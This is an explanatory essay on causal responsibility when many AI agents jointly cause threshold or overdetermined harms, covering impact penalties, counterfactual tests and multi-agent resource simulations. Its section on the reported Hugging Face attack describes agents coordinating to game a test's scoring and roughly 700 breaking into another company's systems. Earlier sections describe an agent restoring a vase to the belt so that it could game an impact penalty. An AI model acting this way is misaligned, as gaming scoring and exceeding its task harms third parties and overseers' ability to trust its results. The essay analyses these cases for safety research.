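# Overdetermined and threshold harms from many small AI contributions

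## Redundant causes, thresholds and cumulative harm

An overdetermined harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. Suppose two factories each release enough waste to block the same water intake, and the treatment plant shuts down. If either factory had held its waste back, the plant would still have shut down. A threshold harm occurs only when many contributions together reach some level, and it too may have more contributions than were needed. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about such cases. The usual test for whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. Under that test, no single participant in these cases counts as a cause, although the participants together plainly did the damage.

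The same cases arise for AI agents, programs that act on their own in a shared environment. A hundred agents may each draw water, or send requests to a server, in amounts that would be harmless on their own. If any ninety-nine of them would have done the damage, no single agent could have prevented it by abstaining. Researchers who want to limit the harm an agent does often try to measure its effect, and in these cases the result depends heavily on what they count as its effect.

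### Impact penalties

Work on this problem in AI began with side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can deduct reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

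Instead of the list, the designer can use an impact penalty. This subtracts from the agent's reward a term that grows with how much the agent has changed the world, so that among several ways of moving the box, the agent prefers one that leaves the rest of the room alone. Amodei and colleagues suggest a preference for small side effects, or a limited "budget" of impact, rather than no impact at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a version of this idea that penalizes actions that greatly alter how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

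It is hard to define what "the agent has changed". If the designer penalised every difference between the room now and the room at the start, the agent would resist all change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other agents, as Amodei and colleagues point out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which an agent under this kind of penalty interfered with processes around it to prevent changes it would not have caused.

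So the penalty needs a rule for which changes count as the agent's own. The usual rule is to compare the outcome with a baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the common baseline as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Amodei and colleagues wrote of "leaving only changes attributable to the agent's intervention". That is a reasonable hope for the vase, since nobody else was about to knock it over. It is much less clear which changes would be left after the comparison if ninety-nine other agents are doing the same thing.

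### Dependence and production

Lawyers compared what happens when someone acts with what would have happened otherwise long before AI researchers did. Under the but-for test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence.

Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility*, a web page for general readers, gives a case that the test handles well. Someone drops a plastic bottle near a river, a waste collector walks past without picking it up, and the bottle washes in. The bottle would not have reached the water if the first person had not littered or if the collector had picked it up, so both failures are causes. The test can give one outcome several causes, and it does not require their shares to add up to one.

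Anyone who applies the test has to decide what to hold fixed when imagining that the act didn't happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory made the approach popular, held the past fixed until about the time of the act. If a hundred agents all acted on the same signal and one of them had abstained, then on Lewis's reading the signal would still have been present and the other ninety-nine would still have acted. This rules out inferring from the one agent's abstention that the signal must have been missing and that the others would therefore have abstained too.

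We must also choose what the agent would have done instead. Collins, Hall and Paul complain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that nobody has laid down precise rules for this. They say people fall back on a natural default, such as assuming that a nerve cell would have stayed idle if it had not fired. For an agent at a well, the natural default is that it draws nothing.

Production is a different relation from dependence. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall uses the term for cases where one event helps to generate or bring about another. Production runs through a connected process from act to outcome, and it can hold even when the outcome would have happened anyway. Dependence and production usually occur together, so few people notice the difference until they meet a case with a redundant cause.

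### Overdetermination and preemption

Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) begins with two rocks that hit a window at the same moment and shatter it, though either would have been enough. Schaffer follows Lewis in calling this redundant causation, which means that several events actually occur and each would have caused the effect without the others. Redundant causation is symmetric, and called overdetermination, when the events are on a par. It is asymmetric, and called preemption, when just one of them actually causes the effect.

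In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the breaking does not depend on her throw, even though her throw caused it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the case to show that the but-for test is not always enough to determine causation.

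The but-for test treats the two cases alike because in both, the breakage doesn't depend on either throw alone. But the test needs a different repair for each case. With Suzy and Billy, a better theory only has to use the fact of whose rock hit, but there is no such fact when both rocks hit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about symmetric cases and that these cases are therefore poor tests of a theory. Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause. The rival view, which Schaffer calls collectivism, is that only the two throws together caused the shattering. Collectivism is awkward for someone assessing a single agent, because it identifies a cause but provides no judgement about that agent.

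Some philosophers have doubted that symmetric overdetermination ever happens. Bunzl argued that when two rocks shatter a glass, each affects exactly how it breaks. Without either rock, the glass would have shattered slightly differently, so the two are joint causes of the actual shattering. Schaffer replied that this standard is so fine that it would make a hound baying in the distance a cause of a murder, since the sound makes some tiny difference to how the murder happens.

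Whether a contribution is redundant depends on how finely one describes the outcome. One contribution of waste may be redundant if the outcome is "the plant shut down", but not if it is "the plant shut down under nine tonnes of waste", because every contribution was needed to reach nine tonnes.

Kim doubted that overdetermination is common, since two rocks would hit a window at once only through a conspiracy or a remarkable coincidence. Schaffer replies with an example of what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called quantitative overdetermination, in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut that a somewhat lighter blow would also have flattened. This requires no coincidence, because the parts of the hammer-head are joined and so arrive together. Agents that run the same software on the same data may also act together without coincidence.

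### How contributions combine

Contributions to a harm can combine in several ways, and much confusion comes from applying a conclusion about one to another. In the simplest case, each contribution is sufficient by itself. Halpern gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. In one version, either event is enough to burn the forest. In another, the forest burns only if both occur.

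The version that needs both contributions is a threshold harm on a very small scale. No contribution is enough alone, and the harm occurs if the total reaches a certain level. Researchers still use examples of this kind to study groups of decision-makers. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories each choose one of two lakes to dump in, and any two loads in the same lake kill its fish.

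When a total *T* has reached a threshold *k*, a contribution of size *c* is pivotal if the total would fall short of the threshold without it, that is, if *T* − *c* < *k*. It is redundant if *T* − *c* ≥ *k*, which means the surplus *T* − *k* is at least as large as *c*.

Suppose a well fails when agents draw 60 units or more, and each agent draws one unit. If exactly 60 agents draw, every one of them is pivotal, because the well would have kept working with 59 draws. If 61 agents draw, none of them is pivotal, because the well would have failed even if any one of them had not drawn. The extra draw makes no difference to the well, but it makes each of the other 60 draws redundant. Each draw is likewise redundant at any total from 61 to 100.

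When contributions are equal in size, each is pivotal only while the total is at least *k* but less than *k* + *c*, a range as wide as one contribution. Splitting the draws into half-units narrows the range to totals of at least 60 but less than 60.5. When sizes differ, a large contribution can remain pivotal after the small ones have become redundant.

In the well with 100 draws, no single draw is sufficient, but any 60 are. Any two groups of 60 overlap, since two separate groups would take 120 draws. The well is therefore not quite a case of symmetric overdetermination like the two rocks, each of which was sufficient alone. It is closer to Mackie's chestnut, where there was more force than needed and no particular part of it was the excess.

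A cumulative harm grows with the total of all contributions. If there is no threshold, each unit passes the but-for test, because without it there would be slightly less harm. Other cumulative harms begin only once the total passes a threshold, after which each further unit adds damage. Past that threshold, a contribution can be redundant to whether any harm occurs and still affect how much occurs.

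Overdetermined and cumulative harms are easy to confuse, so we need to specify the harm before we can say what an agent contributed. Utrecht University describes ocean plastic as overdetermination because the ocean would still be polluted if any one nation's waste were removed. This is correct if "polluted" is a yes-or-no matter. If we measure the plastic in tonnes, the harm is cumulative, and each country adds its own amount.

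### Two worked examples

In the aquifer case, 100 agents share a well and each draws one unit. The well fails completely if they draw 60 or more units in total, and otherwise does not fail at all. Their total is 40 above the threshold, so the well would survive only if at least 41 of them abstained.

The draws must also run over the same period. If the agents took turns, the sixtieth draw would empty the well and the last forty would come too late, like Billy's rock. When the draws are simultaneous, no agent is the sixtieth, and all hundred are alike in every respect that bears on the harm.

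In the two-polluter case, adapted from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60 kg. The fish die if the total reaches *k* kg. Halpern asks which company caused the deaths when *k* is 120, 80 or 50.

| Threshold *k* | A's 100 kg alone | B's 60 kg alone | Both, 160 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | fish live | fish live | fish die |
| 80 kg | fish die | fish live | fish die |
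| 50 kg | fish die | fish die | fish die |

At 120 kg, the case is a threshold harm that needs both loads. At 50 kg, it has the same structure as the two-rocks example. The middle value, 80 kg, is the hard one because A's load is enough by itself and B's is not, and Halpern admits to being unsure of the right answer. The example also needs to stipulate that each company dumps either its whole load or nothing, because under some definitions of cause, whether B counts as a cause at 80 kg depends on what other amounts A could have dumped.

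In each case, it is unclear how much of the harm counts as one agent's impact. For an agent at the well, one could defend answering none of it, a hundredth of it, or all of it. The case of the two companies also raises the question of size. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, imagine one person who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another who dumps 100, and they acknowledge an intuition that the first should bear more of the responsibility. Someone who shares that intuition still has to decide whether the extra weight counts when 100 pounds would have been enough to do the harm. The designer of an impact penalty has to settle these questions because the penalty must subtract a definite amount from each agent's reward.

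## Shared resources and markets used by many AI agents

The well with 100 agents is hypothetical, but researchers have run similar simulations. They give several AI agents a shared stock of fish, grass or electricity, let each agent take what it chooses, and record whether the stock lasts. The agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and groups of them have often ruined a resource that every member needed. It is harder to tell from these simulations what any one agent contributed, because researchers usually record what happened to the group and seldom rerun a simulation with one member missing.

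### Depletion

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agents that share a reserve of electricity. Each agent has surplus power by day and too little at night. By day it can charge its own battery or add some of its surplus to the reserve. At night it can cut its demand, use its battery and request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed the reserve, every agent receives the same fraction of its request and takes the remainder from the public grid.

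The reserve refills like a fish stock, slowly when it is nearly empty or nearly full and fastest when it is half full. If it holds *S*, has capacity *K* and grows at rate *r*, it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round, which is at most *rK*/4. It starts half full, with 30 of a possible 60 kWh. Each agent needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare by day, so the four agents together fall 11 kWh short every round. The researchers varied *r* to set the maximum refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, which made the shortfall 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times that maximum.

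Each agent's prompt gave it the goal of keeping its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. There were 180 runs, ten for each model in each of six conditions.

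The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the rounds, as a fraction of the half-full level. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a round less than half full.

| Model | Need 0.8 × largest refill | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

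All three models kept the reserve well stocked until the group's need exceeded the largest possible refill, and then drained it. At the highest scarcity, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents later in the same run, since more than 90% of the power they had to take from the grid came in the second half. Repeating the highest-scarcity runs with more reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help GPT or Grok.

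The agents could have avoided the damage by cutting some demand and contributing more of their surplus to the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single policy followed by all four agents would have kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. In their calculations, even purely self-interested agents would have preserved it if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The real agents behaved more like impatient ones, but the researchers acknowledge that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern.

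All of these figures describe the group of four agents. The researchers treated each run as one observation because agents that draw on the same reserve are not independent, and they never ran the simulation with three agents. Their averages still allow a rough guess at what would have happened if one agent had drawn nothing. Over the first twelve rounds at the highest scarcity, the GPT agents together requested 1.04 times the largest possible refill, the Grok agents 1.11 times and the Gemini agents 1.48 times. Subtracting one agent's average share, a quarter of the requests, lowers these figures to about 0.78, 0.83 and 1.11. So one GPT or Grok agent might have saved the reserve by drawing nothing, while one Gemini agent might not have. This assumes that the other three would have made the same requests, but they might not have, because each agent could see how full the reserve was.

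A group of four is a poor model of the well because each member accounts for a quarter of the demand. If 100 agents had made the same total requests as the four GPT agents and one had abstained, the figure would have fallen only from 1.04 to 1.03, and the group would still have taken more than the reserve could replace.

The energy study builds on GovSim, a simulation platform introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends for good. The other two scenarios have the same mathematics. In one, shepherds graze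 sheep on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute 1% of a river with every pallet of goods they make.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most of the other models never did. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. The agents also did much better when the prompt included what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. This shifts an agent's attention from the effect of its own catch, which may be small, to the effect of everyone doing the same.

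Several of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, with an average catch of 20 tons per agent. Suppose each of the five agents had asked for exactly 20 tons. If one had abstained, 20 tons would have been left and the stock would have recovered to 40. Each agent would therefore have been pivotal if the harm is "the lake was empty after a month". If the harm is "the lake was empty within a year", we cannot tell whether any agent was pivotal, because that depends on what all five would have done in the following months.

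One of the GovSim experiments comes closer to measuring a single agent's effect. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern before a fifth agent arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Only 5 of these 15 groups (33.3%) lasted the year, compared with 8 of 15 ordinary groups (53.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result also combines the newcomer's own catch with everyone's reactions to it, so it isn't the but-for effect of that catch. The other agents could see what the newcomer took and argue with it, and in one run they persuaded it to take less.

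Later work has largely confirmed the GovSim results while showing how much they depend on the set-up. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reproduced the finding that larger models do better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt about everyone doing the same. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), five agents who could write and vote on binding rules for their fishery proposed rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. So overuse is not a fixed trait of AI agents. Two of the three tested models that drained the energy reserve are small and cheap, and the strongest current models may not do the same.

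### Crowding

Agents can also block one another by choosing the same thing at the same time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Theory of Scene* by having two copies of one model clear eight coloured balls from a table. At each step, both agents picked a ball simultaneously without communicating, and a ball was removed only if exactly one agent had picked it. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never cleared the table in the ten steps allowed, even when the researchers named one agent Leader and the other Follower. Both agents had the same view of the table and reasoned their way to the same ball, then revised their choices in the same way and collided again. More randomness led them to pick different balls on some steps, but not reliably.

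If two agents pick the same ball, both are needed for the collision, since either could have prevented it by picking another ball. If a third agent also picks that ball, each of the three is redundant, because the other two would still collide. This reasoning depends on one agent choosing differently while the others choose as before, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

In financial markets, many AI traders might buy or sell together because they reason alike. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which even different language models produced strikingly similar outputs, so this could happen even if the traders don't all use the same model. But picking balls from a table is very different from trading, and similar outputs in general do not establish that AI traders would all sell on the same day.

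*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market, although the trouble starts with deliberate manipulation. Between 100 and 2,000 agents send messages over a social network and trade for thirty simulated days. In the main scenario, a minority of harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to profit from the higher price. The researchers count a run as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and either the price moves far out of line or trading becomes very difficult. They chose the cut-offs for "widely" and "far" themselves, and these do not match any regulator's limits.

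At every society size, collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, then became common over a narrow range as their share rose. In a society of 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them, or about 5 agents, were harmful. In a society of 2,000, it reached 50% at 2.2%, or 44 agents. Collapse therefore took more harmful agents in a larger society, but a smaller share of the population.

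Zhang and colleagues also increased the size of the society while holding the number of manipulators fixed. In their statistical fit, doubling the society's size cut the severity of the disruption by about 40%. In other runs that stayed below the point of collapse, doubling the number of manipulators roughly doubled the severity. Below that point, the disruption therefore resembled a cumulative harm, in which each manipulator adds a similar amount.

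Near the threshold, each additional manipulator in a society of 1,000 would raise the chance of collapse by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Where the researchers could measure the whole transition, the chance rose from 10% to 90% as the harmful share of agents grew by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, which would be 13 to 28 agents in a society of that size. This estimate is for adding any one manipulator to a typical run, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular manipulator was needed in a run that did collapse. Collapse also depended on ordinary agents passing on the manipulators' messages and trading on them.

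The simulation only weakly supports the worry about traders acting alike. Doubling the average number of connections between agents lowered the failure point by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents more inclined to follow what others told them hardly moved it. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when honest traders independently reach the same decision. Most of their agents followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a few. The failure point still fell with size when the researchers removed the language models. The results are therefore better evidence about how a crowd of traders responds to manipulation than about how language models trade.

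### Overload

Agents can also overload a computer system they share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a real case at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many agents were installing software from one internal server, and on July 4, 2026, the volume of their activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened an investigation, paused some of its tests and moved to a fresh copy of the server two days later.

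This outage has much the same structure as the well, but METR attributes it to the agents' activity as a whole. To judge whether one agent mattered, an investigator would need to know how much load the server could handle, how much it was under when it failed, and how much of that load came from that agent.

Agents soon found a way to leave messages for one another on the new server, which caused a milder kind of congestion. By the evening of July 9, the message list had grown to 14 megabytes, and some agents began setting up separate mailboxes to avoid it. This harm was cumulative, since every message made the list slightly longer.

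Crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies and others can burden a public website in the same way. The site's operator may be able to tell from its records how many requests each crawler made, but not whether the site would have stayed up if one of them had made none.

Overload is also harder to prevent when the agents belong to different owners. OpenAI could pause its own tests, but a company that runs one crawler cannot control the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

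### The attack on Hugging Face

METR focused mainly on a more serious event that began a few days after the outage. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used the message board, mostly to look for ways to trick the test's scoring system. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to try to learn how the scoring worked. They gained access to private records and code.

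This was a real event, and METR had unusually good records of it: more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to sort through this material, and it warns that these agents made mistakes. It counted the participants but did not assess how much damage they did, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from the investigation.

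Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this in its recorded reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this passage and argues that AI systems can be well behaved individually and still cause harm together. The attack is a poor example of that, since breaking into another company's computers is wrong even for a single agent. The energy simulation is a better example, because requesting electricity from a shared reserve is harmless until the total grows too large.

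METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. The attack went ahead, so that agent's abstention was not enough to prevent it. The outcome might have been different if one of the 700 participants had refused, because some of them did much more than others. METR did not try to reconstruct the attack with a participant removed, so it does not show that any particular one was dispensable.

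One agent, for example, found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private files, and hundreds of others soon joined in. If no other agent would have made these discoveries, the attack depended on this one. If another was about to make them, this is a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock arriving just before Billy's. Duplicate discoveries are plausible, since agents independently set up more than one message board and two separately came up with the idea of mailboxes. But METR concluded that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This suggests that no single agent was sufficient for everything the group did, but it does not show which agents were necessary.

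The closest thing to an experiment happened by accident early on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. This may mean that the attack depended on those agents as a group, but the remaining agents also had other reasons to give up, since the attack had not revealed how the scoring worked. Hugging Face shut them out the following day. Even if the stoppage did end most of the activity, too many agents stopped at once to tell what difference any one of them made.

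## Counterfactual dependence as a measure of one agent's impact

An impact penalty requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without one agent, a comparison METR did not make. The agent makes this comparison itself, using a model of its surroundings to predict what would happen if it did nothing. The result is a numerical version of the but-for test, and when a hundred agents cause damage together, it can be zero for each of them.

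### How the penalty works

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's total reward at each step is

*r* − *β* · *d*(actual state; baseline state)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the two states, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to shorten its walk.

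The baseline state depends on what the designer substitutes for the agent's act. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the real world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Later work more often uses a "no-op", an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. The inaction baseline is the state that results if the agent takes the no-op throughout the run.

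That baseline can encourage strange behaviour. In one experiment on relative reachability, an agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent was penalised for as long as the vase stayed whole. Under several versions of the penalty, it learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

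Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by restarting the comparison at every step. Their stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing now, given everything it has already done. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes a similar comparison between a language-model agent's proposed action and a cautious default. At the well, each agent acts only once, so both inaction baselines give the same result.

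The designer must also decide what everyone else does in the imagined world. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a situation with variables and equations that link them. To imagine that an act did not happen, we set that act's variable to a new value and leave all the other equations unchanged. In the well example, each agent has a variable that equals 1 if it draws and 0 if it doesn't, and the well fails if the variables add up to 60 or more. Setting one agent's variable to 0 leaves the other 99 at 1, so the well still fails.

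Changing one agent's action can change what other agents do even when the equations stay the same, because an equation can describe a reaction. Suppose exactly 60 agents draw while another waits to take any unit that someone leaves. If one of the 60 abstains, the waiting agent draws instead and the well fails anyway, so the abstainer's draw had no impact. If we hold the waiting agent to what it really did, which was nothing, the well survives, so the draw's impact was the whole harm. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, would replay an incident both ways, once with the other agents free to compensate and once with some of them fixed at what they did.

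### Why the term vanishes

The last ingredient is the distance. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(actual; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *s* in the set *S*, and *R*(*x*; *y*) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a list of goals:

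penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Each formula subtracts a value in one world from the same value in the other. Suppose one of the goals is to pump water from a working well. The agent can't achieve it after either 100 draws or 99, so the difference is zero. Raising *β* does not help, because *β* times zero is zero. The formulas may penalize the agent for other changes, such as the unit of water now in its own tank, but that penalty would be the same if the well had survived.

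"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" describes a version of this problem with a single agent. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. The paper suggests a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such defaults are hard to define for every task. A better default would not help in the well example, because the agent's default of drawing nothing is already harmless and the other 99 agents would still cause the damage.

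### The starting state as a baseline

A designer could avoid a zero penalty by comparing the present with the start of the run, when the well was working. If the harm of the failed well is *H*, each agent receives the full penalty *H* after 100 draws. But an agent that had drawn nothing would also have received *H*, because the other 99 agents would still have ruined the well. The penalty therefore gives an agent that can only draw or abstain no reason to abstain.

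It does give an agent a reason to interfere with the others, if it can. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* demonstrates this interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with either of the two distance measures above learned to remove the dish, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Under both inaction baselines, they almost always left it on the belt.

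At the well, the same incentive would lead an agent to stop others from drawing more than 59 units in total. Some people might welcome that because it would prevent a harm, unlike stopping a customer from eating lunch. But the penalty treats the well's failure and the customer's lunch alike, as changes from the starting state. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) set aside the starting-state baseline because it encourages such interference.

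### The aquifer case

With an inaction baseline, one agent's score in the aquifer case is the harm that occurs minus the harm that would have occurred if it had drawn no water. The table shows this score for different numbers of agents drawing.

| Agents drawing | Total harm | Score of each agent that drew | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | *H* | *H* | 60*H* |
| 61 | *H* | 0 | 0 |
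| 100 | *H* | 0 | 0 |

When all 100 agents draw, they ruin the well, but their scores sum to zero. When exactly 60 draw, the harm depends on every draw, so each agent scores the whole harm and the scores sum to 60 times the harm that occurred. Each score correctly measures the difference one agent made, but the scores should not be treated as parts of a total.

Halpern's comparison of two elections has the same structure. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, no voter could have changed the result alone, but if the candidate wins 6 to 5, any of the six winning voters could have. Adding up the voters' individual impacts would therefore give zero victories in the first election and six in the second, although the votes caused one victory in each.

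The jump from 0 to *H* also makes the score very sensitive to the agent's predictions. An agent that expects 59 others to draw from the well will calculate an impact of *H*, while one that expects 60 others will calculate zero. Naiff and Goel stress that any real agent must compute its impact from an imperfect model of the world, and they worry that it would have an incentive to adjust the model until its impact looked low. The agent that expects 59 others could do this by raising its prediction by one.

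Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that being pivotal is enough for high impact. They imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter on election day. The apricots change the voter's choice, which decides a very close election. They argue that this should count as a low impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election and nobody could have predicted that this one would. They therefore measure impact by what one could expect in advance. Similarly, an agent that did not know how many others would draw would have an expected effect between zero and the whole harm.

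### The two-polluter case

In the river example, A dumps 100 kg and B dumps 60 kg, and the threshold for killing the fish is 120 kg. Neither load would kill the fish alone, so both companies are but-for causes. Each scores *H*, the harm of the dead fish, and their scores sum to 2*H*.

At a threshold of 80 kg, the fish would have lived without A's load but not without B's, so A scores *H* and B scores 0. These scores happen to add up to the harm, although they give B's 60 kg no weight. At a threshold of 50 kg, either load alone would have killed the fish, so both companies score 0.

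The combined score therefore falls from 2*H* to *H* to 0 as the river becomes more fragile, even though the companies do the same thing and the same fish die each time. A company would get its lowest score by polluting a river so fragile that its neighbour was already certain to kill everything in it.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, get the same pattern of verdicts from a stricter test. They hold an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. In their example, 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. If two factories dump 20 kg and 10 kg, only the one that dumped 20 kg is responsible. If they dump 10 kg each, both are responsible, and if they dump 20 kg each, neither is. Jiang and Naumov call this last result a responsibility gap.

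Their test would leave the harm to the well without a responsible agent in more cases than the but-for test does. When exactly 60 agents draw, each could have saved the well by abstaining, provided that the other 40 still drew nothing. But none could have guaranteed that the well would be saved, because those 40 were free to draw. Under their test, therefore, no agent is responsible, however many draw.

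Making the agents act in turn closes some of the gap. Suppose both factories hold 20 kg and the second knows what the first did. If the first holds back and the second dumps, the second is responsible, since it could have saved the fish. If the first dumps, the fish die whatever the second does, but the first could not have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because the second might still have dumped. Jiang and Naumov hold the first factory responsible in a different sense, because holding back would have ensured that anyone who then killed the fish was responsible for it. This identifies someone to hold to account, but it doesn't apply to simultaneous draws from a well because it requires the agents to act in turn.

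### Harms without a threshold

The same errors can occur without a threshold, when harm changes smoothly with the number of agents. Let *h*(*n*) be the harm done by *n* agents that each contribute the same amount. One agent's score is *h*(*n*) − *h*(*n* − 1), so the scores sum to *n* times that difference, as if every agent were the last to join. This sum equals the total harm only if the last agent adds as much harm as the average agent.

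| Harm from *n* agents | Total harm at *n* = 100 | One agent's score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| *n*² | 10,000 | 199 | 19,900 |
| √*n* | 10 | about 0.05 | about 5 |
| 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) | about 1,000 | about 0.003 | about 0.3 |

The first row describes a harm that grows in proportion to what agents contribute, such as tonnes of plastic in the ocean. Each agent's score is the amount it added, and the scores sum to the total. Counterfactual dependence measures each agent's impact correctly here, regardless of who acted first or what the others did.

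Harm can grow with the square of the number of agents when they interfere with one another. Suppose each of 100 agents posts one message on a shared board and every agent has to read the whole board, which makes 10,000 readings. Without one of the agents, there would be 99 messages and 99 readers, or 9,801 readings, so that agent's score is 199. The hundred scores sum to 19,900 because each reading counts twice, once for the writer and once for the reader, except for the 100 readings in which an agent reads its own message.

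When harm levels off as agents are added, the last agent adds less than the average, so the scores add up to less than the total harm. In the table's last row, each new agent does a tenth of the damage that remains to be done. The first agent does 100 units of damage, but the hundredth does almost none. Together the agents do nearly 1,000 units of damage, but their scores add up to about 0.3 of a unit.

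Both errors occur in the well example. The harm jumps at the sixtieth draw and stays flat after that, so the scores add up to far too much if there are exactly sixty draws and are all zero if there are more. Splitting the draws into smaller amounts would not fix this, because even more agents would each score *H* whenever their draws were pivotal.

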